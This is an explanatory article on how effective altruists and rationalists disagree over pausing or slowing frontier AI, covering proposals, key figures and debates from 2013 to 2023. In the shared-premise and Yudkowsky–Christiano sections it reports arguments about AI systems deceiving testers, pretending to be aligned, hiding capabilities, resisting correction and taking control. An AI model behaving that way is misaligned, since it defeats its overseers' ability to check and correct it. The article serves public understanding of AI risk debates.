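# The dispute among effective altruists and rationalists over pausing or slowing AI development

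## The two communities and what they mean by pausing and slowing

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. The rationalist community is a looser group of writers and readers, centred on the website LessWrong and related blogs, who study how people reason and how to reason better. Both took shape in the 2000s and 2010s, and both came to see advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction years before most politicians or journalists considered the idea. People disagree, both within each community and between the two, about whether anyone should stop or slow AI development because of this risk.

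Effective altruism has more than one starting point. In 2007 two former hedge fund employees, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell in the United States to find the charities that achieve the most with each dollar. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and the physician Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can in Oxford. Its members pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income. In 2012 Ord and MacAskill set up the Centre for Effective Altruism as an umbrella for that group and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Effective altruists debate on the EA Forum and meet in local and university groups and at conferences.

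The early effective altruism movement cared mostly about extreme poverty. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, its leading thinkers then began to give more weight to people not yet born, and preventing extinction became a higher priority because extinction would cancel all future lives. By 2019 they regarded rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the next century. The movement's biggest funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It made AI risk a grant area in 2016 and has put more than $530 million into it, by Justen's count. Justen discloses working at a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds. But *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that active effective altruists, drawn from more than ten cause areas, generally rated AI risk as a less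 promising cause than some others.

The rationalist community traces back to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list for people who hoped technology would lift the limits on human life. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined it as a teenager, and in 1998 he wanted superhuman intelligence to arrive as fast as possible. By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, and Justen writes that he never found an answer that satisfied him. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based in Berkeley, California. In 2009 he started LessWrong, where his long series of essays on reasoning, the Sequences, became the community's common reading. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops, began as an offshoot of MIRI in 2012. The community's other main meeting place is the blog of a San Francisco Bay Area psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander. He started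 it as Slate Star Codex in 2013 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since 2021.

The two memberships partly overlap. In LessWrong's 2024 reader survey, 26 per cent of respondents considered themselves part of effective altruism, 31 per cent said "sorta" and 43 per cent said no, compared with 28, 35 and 37 per cent the year before. In the EA community's own survey, the share of respondents who had first heard of the movement through LessWrong fell from 39 per cent in 2014 to single digits by 2024. About a fifth still named LessWrong as important in getting them involved. A quarter named Astral Codex Ten, though that share falls to 17 per cent without the people who reached the survey through that blog.

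The survey respondents were volunteers, and LessWrong's 2024 survey had only 279 of them. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports roughly 1,850 respondents to that year's EA survey, and Astral Codex Ten's survey drew nearly 6,000. Still, the results match members' own accounts that many people belong to both communities and that newcomers to effective altruism are now much more likely to arrive through 80,000 Hours than through Yudkowsky's essays.

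### The shared premise

The worried members of both communities share an argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Companies are trying to build it, and nobody has shown how to make such a system's goals match what people intend, a problem known as alignment. Engineers train today's models on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, which people who want to hit the brakes say has made alignment harder (NPR, 2025). A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction and the means to succeed. It could then kill everyone, or humanity could permanently lose control of its own future. Some senior people at leading AI companies share the worry. Kaste notes in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic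 signed a public statement acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI". Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

### From a permanent ban to no slowdown

People who accept all of this still want very different things, most of which are described as "pausing" or "slowing down" AI. Their proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of building stronger ones. The proposals differ in who must stop, what they must stop doing, and what would let them start again.

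| Proposal | Who must stop | What they stop | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Every developer in every country | Building superintelligence; weaker or specialised AI may go on | For good | Nothing, unless governments repeal it |
| Pause until alignment is solved | Every frontier developer, normally under an international agreement | Training models above some level of capability or computing power | Unknown, possibly decades | Convincing evidence that a superintelligence would be safe |
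| Fixed-term pause | Every frontier developer, by choice or by government order | Training models stronger than a named one | A set period, such as six months | The calendar |
| Conditional pause | Any developer whose model reaches a stated danger level | Further training or release of such models | As long as the safeguards are missing | Safeguards that meet a standard set beforehand |
| Pacing, or slowdown | Nobody stops; frontier developers go slower | Work faster than the limit, through waiting periods or caps on research computing | As long as the limits stay in force | A decision to loosen or lift them |
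| No slowdown | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The best-known fixed-term proposal is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. It called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed, so the companies with the most to stop were not asking for a pause. Yudkowsky thought the letter far too weak and responded in *Time* with a demand to "shut it all down". Ough reports that in September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence altogether.

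AI companies have been more willing to adopt conditional pauses than other kinds. In a responsible scaling policy, a company publicly commits to add safeguards, or hold back, when its models reach danger levels it has defined in advance. If its safeguards keep up with its models, the company may never have to pause. This appeals to people who want the work to continue, but people who think the company will be judging its own compliance object to it.

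The rows in the table are less distinct than they look. The 2023 letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, so the pause could have run longer. A pause until alignment is solved would become a permanent ban if nobody ever solved it, and would be short if the people judging the solution were easily satisfied, so its length depends heavily on who judges. A conditional pause with a low enough threshold would amount to an immediate pause for everyone.

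A pause of any length can be unilateral or joint. In a unilateral pause, one company halts its own training without any promise from its rivals. Many people who would welcome a halt by everyone think a halt by one careful company would be a mistake. A joint pause is difficult because each party needs to know that the others have stopped. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal for a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause or slowdown. Such a mechanism would matter for nearly every option in the table that requires rivals to trust each other, but it would not settle which option to choose.

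The position in the table's last row has its own movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), which emerged on Twitter in late 2022. Its followers want AI to advance with as little regulation as possible. They argue that delay would postpone discoveries and lose lives that better medicine would have saved. They also fear that governments will use safety rules to gain power over citizens, or that large companies will use them to shut out small ones. Prospect describes their moral claim as a debt to future generations, and concern for those generations is also why effective altruists worry about extinction. Few accelerationists belong to either community, but at least one well-known effective altruist has come to the same position.

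### Why "doomers against moderates" is only a rough description

Newspapers and participants often describe the dispute as one between doomer rationalists, who want AI development to stop, and moderate effective altruists, who would rather slow it, attach conditions to it, or work inside the companies. This description is partly right. Justen finds that the two networks differ most clearly in their views of Anthropic, which seven senior OpenAI staff founded in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership on safety. Many people around Yudkowsky see it as another company building a dangerous technology, and a hypocritical one. Many around Open Philanthropy see it as the cautious company that might prevent a disaster. They argue that only a company at the frontier can do the important alignment research on the models that matter, set standards its competitors feel pressed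 to match, and be believed when it warns of danger.

The description fits individuals poorly, though, partly because of the word "doomer." Ough uses it for people who argue that we face a high risk of extinction from AI. A person can hold that view while working at Anthropic, so knowing that someone is a doomer in this sense gives little indication of what they want done about the risk.

Scott Alexander is about as central to the rationalist community as anyone except Yudkowsky, and in late 2026 he argued against companies stopping on their own. Holly Elmore, by contrast, became a campaigner for a pause after organising effective altruists at Harvard, writing one of the EA Forum's most influential posts and working on the welfare of wild animals. Forum members disagree about whether she still counts as a prominent effective altruist. Some cite her record. Others answer that pause campaigners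 are a fringe within the movement and that she does not speak for it, and one had the impression that she had knowingly given up influence there because she found effective altruism too constraining.

Matthew Barnett fits the description least. He had worked at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and had argued publicly for years against slowing the technology down. When he co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to speed it up, someone on X called him a "sellout and traitor"; forum members identified the writer as Elmore. Barnett replied on the EA Forum that he still considered himself an effective altruist "in the senses that matter". He listed the principles he had in mind, none of which refers to AI: using evidence and reason to improve the world, choosing problems by their scale, and not discounting people because they are foreign or animals because they are animals.

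Apart from any disagreement about AI, some of Barnett's critics suspected that he was using work paid for by safety-focused funders to build a company with the opposite purpose. Barnett denied it, saying that the startup had separate funding and would not "meaningfully" use the datasets and tools from his earlier jobs. One critic found the word "meaningfully" too vague. Several others who disagreed with him about AI still defended his claim to be an effective altruist, arguing that effective altruism is a way of choosing what to do and does not dictate the answer.

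In that exchange, Barnett also said that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value for much of the movement, while others said that PauseAI, the advocacy group that campaigns for a halt, was not mainstream by the movement's standards. Both claims can be true, because a movement may strongly favour slowing AI in general while most of its members keep their distance from the people demanding a full stop. The six rows above are consistent with this. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) similarly describes the wider public argument as a range of competing voices rather than a clash between two sides.

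### Four questions that the dispute mixes

Separating four questions makes much of the dispute easier to follow. How likely is a catastrophe if AI development continues as it is? Could anyone stop development? Would trying to stop it, and perhaps failing, do harm? Is building this technology wrong in itself, whatever the consequences of refusing?

The first three work together, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let *s* be the chance that a campaign wins an effective stop, *b* the amount by which such a stop would cut the risk of catastrophe, and *h* the amount by which a failed campaign would raise it. Trying lowers the risk overall if

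*s* × *b* > (1 − *s*) × *h*.

In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent and a real stop would halve it, so *b* is 15 percentage points. If the campaign has one chance in ten of success, it is worth attempting only if failure would add less than about 1.7 points of risk. Someone who puts the risk at 60 per cent and also expects a stop to halve it could tolerate 3.3 points. Someone who keeps the risk at 30 per cent but gives the campaign three chances in ten could tolerate 6.4. On these figures, tripling the estimated chance of political success strengthens the case for the campaign more than doubling the estimated risk does, and two people who are equally afraid of AI can easily disagree about whether to attempt it.

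So it matters which harms *h* includes. A campaign might persuade only the most careful company to stop, giving the lead to less careful ones. Researchers might keep accumulating chips and better methods during a pause, so that progress jumps when it ends, an effect known as overhang. A failed demand for a complete stop might use up the goodwill needed for a smaller measure. Pause advocates tend to think these harms are small or speculative. Moderates often think they outweigh the benefit, and the two groups can disagree about this even when they fully agree about the danger. The inequality also leaves out the medicine and growth that a successful stop would delay, which accelerationists would raise first.

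The fourth question does not fit into the arithmetic. Someone who believes that nobody has the right to build something that might kill everyone will think an engineer should refuse to work on it, even if a less scrupulous engineer then takes the job. Most of the audience for this argument reasons differently. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, 62 per cent of respondents leaned towards consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results, and 8 per cent towards deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong regardless of their results. Barnett's complaint about a "sacred" value is in effect that people have moved the dispute from the first three questions to the fourth. He wrote that the case for slowing down rests on many uncertain empirical assumptions, yet parts of the community treat it as central to who they are. That would not persuade someone who objects to the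 act of building, because they see the uncertainty as a reason to stop.

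## Before 2023: agreement on the danger, but no campaign to stop

Before 2023, hardly anyone in either community asked AI developers to stop, even among people who expected the technology to kill everyone. Many of them worked on making AI safe, and some took care not to speed it up. But most thought a public campaign for a halt was hopeless, because they doubted that governments would understand the danger. Some thought it would backfire, because a government that noticed advanced AI might fund more of it. The alternative plan was to solve alignment before anyone built a superintelligence, and for some years that looked like a better use of a small number of researchers than politics did.

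### The conversation of 27 October 2013

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a 62-page transcript, is a detailed early record of this thinking. The participants were Yudkowsky; Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director; Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there who now runs Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published the transcript with a list of the main disagreements that all five had approved. MIRI also edited and paraphrased the conversation, so the transcript is a better guide to people's positions than to their exact words.

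Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem and he didn't expect it to start, so MIRI would find people who could work out the theory of a "Friendly AI", one with goals that are good for humanity, and raise the money to pay them. He had little hope that handing safety results to a careless project thirty years later would work, because he thought engineers would have to design a system for safety from the ground up.

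The idea of stopping everyone from building AI came up only in passing. Yudkowsky had said that an AI that only answered questions and had no goals of its own might be possible, but would take about fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser remarked that many approaches would open up "if we get to convince the whole world to stop building AI". Nobody pursued the idea.

Karnofsky took politics seriously, saying that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to do certain things with it until they were ready, often with a government taking control. He also thought it wasn't hard to win over powerful people once a technology had implications for national security. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do this for AI. He ranked threats by how easily a government could understand them, from asteroids through global warming, engineered viruses and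 nanotechnology to AI, and thought governments would stop understanding somewhere between the viruses and the nanotechnology. He could imagine leading AI researchers getting $100 million out of politicians by talking about terrorists, but was less sure that anyone could explain Friendly AI to them. Amodei was more hopeful, and recalled that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

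Some of the group worried that publishing even safety research could be dangerous. Yudkowsky guessed that specifying the right goals was 10 per cent of the work of building a Friendly AI, and that the other 90 per cent was building the rest of the system rigorously enough for those goals to survive as it improved itself. Published work on that larger part could help someone build an unsafe AI. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to be much more public, because he thought the problem was far too hard for a team that Yudkowsky had trained himself and needed an academic field the size of string theory. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky replied that he would like this much better if he could see how everyone could know how to build a safe AI without anyone having learned to build an unsafe one five years earlier.

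They spent much of the day on a technical question that came back in 2022. Yudkowsky asked the others to imagine an AI whose goal is to make people smile, and which can at first do so only by making them happy. It passes ten thousand tests, because the tests can't reveal its goal while it is too weak to get smiles any other way. Later it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly and covers the world in smiley faces. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a system like that would be too badly made to become very powerful. Amodei suggested that safety and competence might go together, so that many potentially dangerous AIs would fail before they became a threat. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but he thought it could work without being safe.

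Several later positions are already recognisable here. Amodei called the difficulty of seeing what happens inside an AI the "linchpin" of the debate, and Yudkowsky agreed that Friendly AI would be much easier if seeing inside turned out to be easy. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, wanted to leave the hardest problems until better AI tools could help solve them, which is close to what safety-minded companies now hope to do. The political positions of 2023 would be harder to predict from those of 2013. Karnofsky thought governments might agree to hold a technology back, while Yudkowsky, who would later demand a worldwide shutdown in *Time*, thought they could not do this with AI.

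### Working inside the laboratories

For researchers who needed capable AI systems to study, the obvious place to go was a company building them. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that said it wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole, and Amodei joined it. In a July 2017 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, quoted in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026), he said that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to arrive. Christiano eventually ran the company's language model alignment team (Filan 2021). 80,000 Hours titled the episode "The world needs AI researchers. Here's how to become one", which was broadly its advice at the time to people who worried about AI.

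The strategy was for people who cared about safety to take jobs at a leading laboratory, test their ideas on the newest models, and gain a say in what the laboratory released. Once several laboratories employed such people, the laboratories were supposed to find it easier to cooperate, and they wouldn't have to cut corners on safety to keep up with each other. Amodei told 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race and hoped that even organisations that came late to AI would cooperate.

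OpenAI's leaders did hear a proposal along these lines from Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested that OpenAI could build a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. In the *New Yorker* account that Alexander quotes, Hedley remembered Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, repeatedly turning the conversation back to raising money and winning. This is the recollection of one participant, who lost the argument, but it shows that some safety-minded staff were thinking about agreements between companies long before any of them publicly asked for a slowdown.

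Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Scott Alexander wrote at the time that most of OpenAI's top alignment researchers had left together "for poorly-understood reasons" (quoted on the index page *Paul Christiano*). Christiano also left and started a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders had failed to get the influence they wanted at OpenAI, so they started their own laboratory.

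Critics object that all of this sped up the race it was meant to calm. Safety research at a frontier company may make its models more useful and easier to sell. Christiano and Amodei, for example, helped develop a way of training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, which later became important for turning language models into products. A laboratory with a reputation for caution can also attract talented people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. And when such people found a new company, existing companies face another competitor.

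Defenders answer that the other laboratories would have gone ahead anyway, with fewer people inside arguing for caution. The strength of this answer depends on how fast AI would have advanced without those people, which nobody can observe. Many of the people best placed to judge now have a financial stake in one of the companies. By 2022, however, the cooperation Amodei had hoped for in 2017 had not happened, and one more company was working at the frontier.

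### Yudkowsky despairs and Christiano disagrees

In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", according to its 2024 strategy update. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued about the difficulty of alignment in a long series of online conversations that Soares moderated. Christiano and Karnofsky were among those who joined later.

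On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke, but his pessimism was serious. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, summarises his claims that humanity is very likely doomed, that nobody has a workable plan for alignment, and that people should try to raise the log odds of survival. He proposed thinking of this as dying with more dignity.

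If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and log odds are the logarithm of the odds. On this scale every doubling of the odds counts equally. Going from one chance in a thousand to about two in a thousand counts as much as going from 50 per cent to 67 per cent, so a person who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless can still see their work as achieving something. Yudkowsky also wanted to stop people from making plans that only worked in an unrealistically easy world, or from acting unethically out of desperation. The reply didn't dispute the goal of improving the odds, but its author found talk of dying depressing and doubted that it would help anyone improve them.

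In *AGI ruin*, a list of 43 points published on 5 June, Yudkowsky (2022) explained why he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, to kill everyone. In the fourth point, he argued that simply not building it would not work. The necessary chips were everywhere and the methods kept improving, so within about two years of one developer being able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He thought that if all the powerful developers held back, they would only gain time unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

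Yudkowsky thought humanity needed a "pivotal act". The first developer with a powerful enough aligned AI would use it to do something drastic that prevented anyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he said he wasn't recommending that. So in mid-2022 he was already looking for a way to stop everyone else, but he didn't think governments would provide it. MIRI (2024) later reported that it had become relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier development, even as it grew more pessimistic about solving alignment in time.

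Christiano replied with his own list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which begins with nineteen points of agreement. He accepted that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control away from humanity. He agreed that the world might respond badly even if everyone recognised the risk, and said that the COVID pandemic had lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to the occasion. He also thought it would be hard to persuade the world not to build powerful AI, because that would require a kind of international coordination that had often failed in easier cases. Alexander quotes him elsewhere as putting the chance of doom at "50/50" shortly after AI reaches human level.

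They disagreed about what people can learn before the dangerous moment. Yudkowsky argued that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI is powerful enough that a serious mistake would kill everyone. Engineers can test weaker systems, but he expected the results to stop applying to a system that powerful. A more intelligent system has options that its predecessors lacked, including fooling or overpowering the people who run it, and some of the worst problems might not show up until it has them. If its abilities also grow quickly, many safeguards could fail at about the same time.

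Christiano agreed that there would be no second chance after a sufficiently bad failure, but he thought Yudkowsky repeatedly conflated this with the claim that nobody could learn much about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. In Christiano's view, researchers could build small-scale examples of misaligned AI and see which methods fixed them. They could even study AIs that pretend to be aligned before any AI could do so with catastrophic results. He worried more that companies could make useful products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to learn these lessons in time. He thought this made the institutional problem much harder and the scientific one only somewhat harder.

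They also disagreed about how abrupt the transition would be. Yudkowsky expected sharp jumps in capability, and often described an AI that designs nanotechnology and kills everyone almost at once. Christiano thought less impressive systems would come first and change the world before such an AI existed. He expected AI to get better at research gradually, and thought that by the time it could double the speed of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He also doubted that an AI could hide its abilities for long while its developers kept training it to do impressive things.

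The change he called "gradual" could still be fast. He thought the world would probably become unrecognisable within years of AI first having a large impact, with a real chance that it would take only months. He also thought the end could still come as a sudden coup by AI systems.

This disagreement matters for whether to pause. If Christiano was right, weaker systems provided evidence, and stopping too early would lose some of it. There would also be time to see how things were going and perhaps stop later. If Yudkowsky was right, a developer could pass every available test and still be about to kill everyone, so waiting for clear evidence of danger could mean waiting too long. But Christiano had also agreed that there might be no clear warning that persuaded everyone, which weakens any plan to stop at the last moment.

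Christiano was also more hopeful than Yudkowsky about governments. He argued that Yudkowsky's pivotal acts would require a company to gain overwhelming power, which existing states would rightly see as a threat. He thought ordinary attempts to influence policy were unlikely to succeed, judging by history, but that their chance of success was much higher than the chance of survival Yudkowsky gave humanity.

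He acknowledged that he had mostly stated his disagreements without arguing for them. He also offered to make predictions that could test the two outlooks against each other, and complained that Yudkowsky's confidence went far beyond his published arguments. That complaint was reasonable and justified less certainty of doom, but it didn't show that continuing was safe.

### Grace asks why nobody had tried

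By the end of 2022, some people were wondering why communities so frightened of AI had put so little thought into slowing it down. On 22 December, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the likely effects of advanced AI, argued at length for giving the idea more thought in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022). She joked that people worried about AI had spent 15 years trying to design a perfectly good "god-machine", given up because it was too hard, and then dismissed coordination with other humans as unrealistic. She thought they had been far more ambitious about designing the machine than about coordinating.

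Her proposal for slowing down could include reducing the overall speed of progress, moving people and money to less dangerous work, or halting some kinds of research until there was strong confidence that they were safe. She had no firm view on whether anyone should do any particular one of these, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that people should think seriously about the subject before rejecting it.

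Grace had been collecting objections for months. Three came from an earlier post by Scott Alexander:

- Safety advocates would mostly slow down the United States and the more careful companies, leaving the race to other countries and to reckless developers.
- Coordinating with the whole world looked extremely difficult, especially with large and hostile countries.
- Campaigning against AI researchers would betray people who were friends of the safety community, and whose goodwill helped to get safety taken seriously inside the laboratories.

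She had heard other objections in conversation. Some people thought a delay would gain only a few years, or that nobody could even convince AI professors of the risk, let alone the public. Some thought regulators wouldn't know what to regulate. Some expected advanced AI to reduce other threats to humanity by more than the risk it added. Others thought fast progress might be safer, either because steady work now would avoid a sudden jump later (the worry about overhang), or because safety research is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, so developers should get as close as they can and then stop.

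She suspected that people also had less respectable motives. They hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age, found the research fascinating, or disliked conflict and didn't want to look like Luddites.

Grace argued that restraint would not be radical, because societies had already held back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed around 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists who worked on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, organised a moratorium and then agreed on research guidelines associated with the Asilomar conference. She also listed nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, recreational drugs, and human cloning and genetic modification. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited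 the genes of babies.

She argued that economic pressure was weaker than people assumed, even when nobody was trying to resist it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were then killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

These examples support different conclusions. A lack of interest delayed penicillin, so it is weak evidence about whether people can deliberately stop something they badly want. Nuclear power and fracking were slowed or restricted, but many countries kept using them, so they are better evidence for a slowdown than for a permanent ban. Human genetic modification is probably her best case. Countries might gain an advantage from it, but most have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. However, no company in 2022 was making billions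 from genetically modifying babies. The strep A ban also shows a risk of caution, since it may have led to many deaths.

Grace also thought that when people heard "slowing down AI", they wrongly pictured terrorism or a miraculous agreement between all governments. She listed more ordinary options, such as persuading researchers and funders to stop contributing, regulating computing power, publishing less, and getting laboratories to agree in advance on when they would hold back. She argued that coordination doesn't always need a treaty. For example, hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them beautiful, because it would look strange. Similarly, if most researchers came to see a certain kind of AI as disastrous for its makers too, many would avoid building it for their own sake.

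That last argument works less well for a developer who thinks the danger is small or believes that only rivals will get it wrong. Alexander's first objection was about such developers, and Grace took it up again the following year in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023). She argued that AI differs from an ordinary arms race because the winner might be the AI itself, in which case a developer would not benefit from getting there first. This is a good reason for a government or company that accepts the risk to want a joint stop, but it doesn't help much if a rival disagrees about the risk. The arms-race objection has remained one of the main arguments against stopping alone, a question Grace returned to in 2026.

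Slowing AI down became a much more common goal among people worried about catastrophe around the time her essay appeared. It is hard to say how much the essay contributed, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier and the rest of the world was starting to notice AI.

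## 2023: the six-month letter and the EA Forum debate on a pause

On 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute brought the idea of a pause to a worldwide audience. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange a pause quickly.

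The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, checked by independent auditors, that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They didn't want anyone to withdraw GPT-4 or to stop AI research in general. They said the time had come for two measures that OpenAI had recently written might be important "at some point": independent review before training new systems, and limits on how fast the most advanced developers increased their computing power.

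The request was vague because "more powerful than GPT-4" could refer to computing power, test scores or what a model can do in practice, and the letter gave no number for any of them. Six months also might not be long enough to meet the letter's standard of proof. If the experts had no convincing protocols by then, somebody would have to decide whether to extend the pause, and the signatories hadn't proposed anyone.

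Business Insider counted 1,125 early signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total on the institute's site later reached 31,810. The Verge also listed the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company.

No leading laboratory announced the pause and no government ordered one, but the letter did get people talking about slowing AI. In a YouGov poll the following week, between 58 and 61 per cent of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51 per cent support.

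### Yudkowsky asks for much more

Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in *Time*, he called six months "better than no moratorium" and said he respected the signatories, but he thought they were understating the danger and asking for too little. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe, in the sense of not killing literally everyone, could easily take half that long.

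He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

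A year earlier, Yudkowsky had expected no help from governments. Now friends were telling him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they said maybe nobody should build AGI. He wrote that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope".

Much of the EA Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* was about the airstrike passage. Defenders said that Yudkowsky was only being frank about how countries enforce a treaty against something more dangerous than nuclear weapons. One pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another commenter answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that this was no guide to what would happen if someone bombed a data centre in China. A third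 thought the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 per cent, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20 per cent.

Some forum members also worried that the article would put people off. One of them tested this by sending it to four friends outside effective altruism and AI. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought it sensible to slow down drastically if experts took the possibility seriously. The second found the article overwrought but also wanted safeguards. The sample is tiny, but these responses are more consistent with the polls than with the fear that ordinary readers would laugh.

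### The debate of September 2023

The six months ran out on 22 September, in the middle of a debate about whether a pause was a good idea at all. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism had invited eleven people to argue about it on the EA Forum, speaking for themselves and not for their employers:

- David Manheim of the research group ALTER
- Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a group that builds and studies open AI models
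- Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy
- Rob Bensinger of MIRI
- Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts
- Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch
- Holly Elmore, who was already campaigning for a pause
- Quintin Pope of Oregon State University
- Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which does safety research
- an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory
- an anonymous professor

The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists posts by nine of them, with none from Shlegeris or the professor.

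In *What's in a Pause?*, which opened the debate on 16 September, Manheim (2023) wrote that he knew of no concrete proposal for a pause that he could support, because nobody had clear criteria, agreement from the necessary parties or a way to monitor compliance. He regarded a voluntary six-month pause as a distraction, though a useful one for making the idea respectable. But he also called AI an emergency and wanted far more than the letter did. He proposed that every country immediately pass a law that, from 2025, would ban models larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed them. In the meantime, he wanted governments to make developers of models larger than GPT-3 report what they were doing. No such regulator was operating by the start of 2025, and developers went on to train larger models without one.

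Belrose (2023) posted the case against a pause, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, on the same day. She argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely by worsening alignment research, causing a sudden jump in AI abilities, and pushing AI development underground or into countries with looser rules. She distinguished the pause that advocates would ideally choose from the one that governments would actually produce after lobbying, and thought people should judge the campaign by the second. She also opposed a perfect global pause, fearing that any world authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

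Barnett said he was quite uncertain about a brief pause, and focused on what would happen if a pause didn't end. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose open-ended legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. He preferred compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for deploying powerful systems.

Elmore wanted a global pause for as long as it took to make further development safe, and she mostly wrote about how to get one. She argued that the safety community had relied on an "inside game" of working within AI companies and quietly advising governments, and had neglected the "outside game" of protests and public pressure. In animal advocacy, her earlier field, farming companies negotiate with moderate groups partly because of pressure from more radical ones. She thought the same could work for AI, since polls already showed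 large majorities in favour of going slowly. She also argued that a simple demand to pause would shift the burden of proof from critics to companies, which would have to show that their products were safe.

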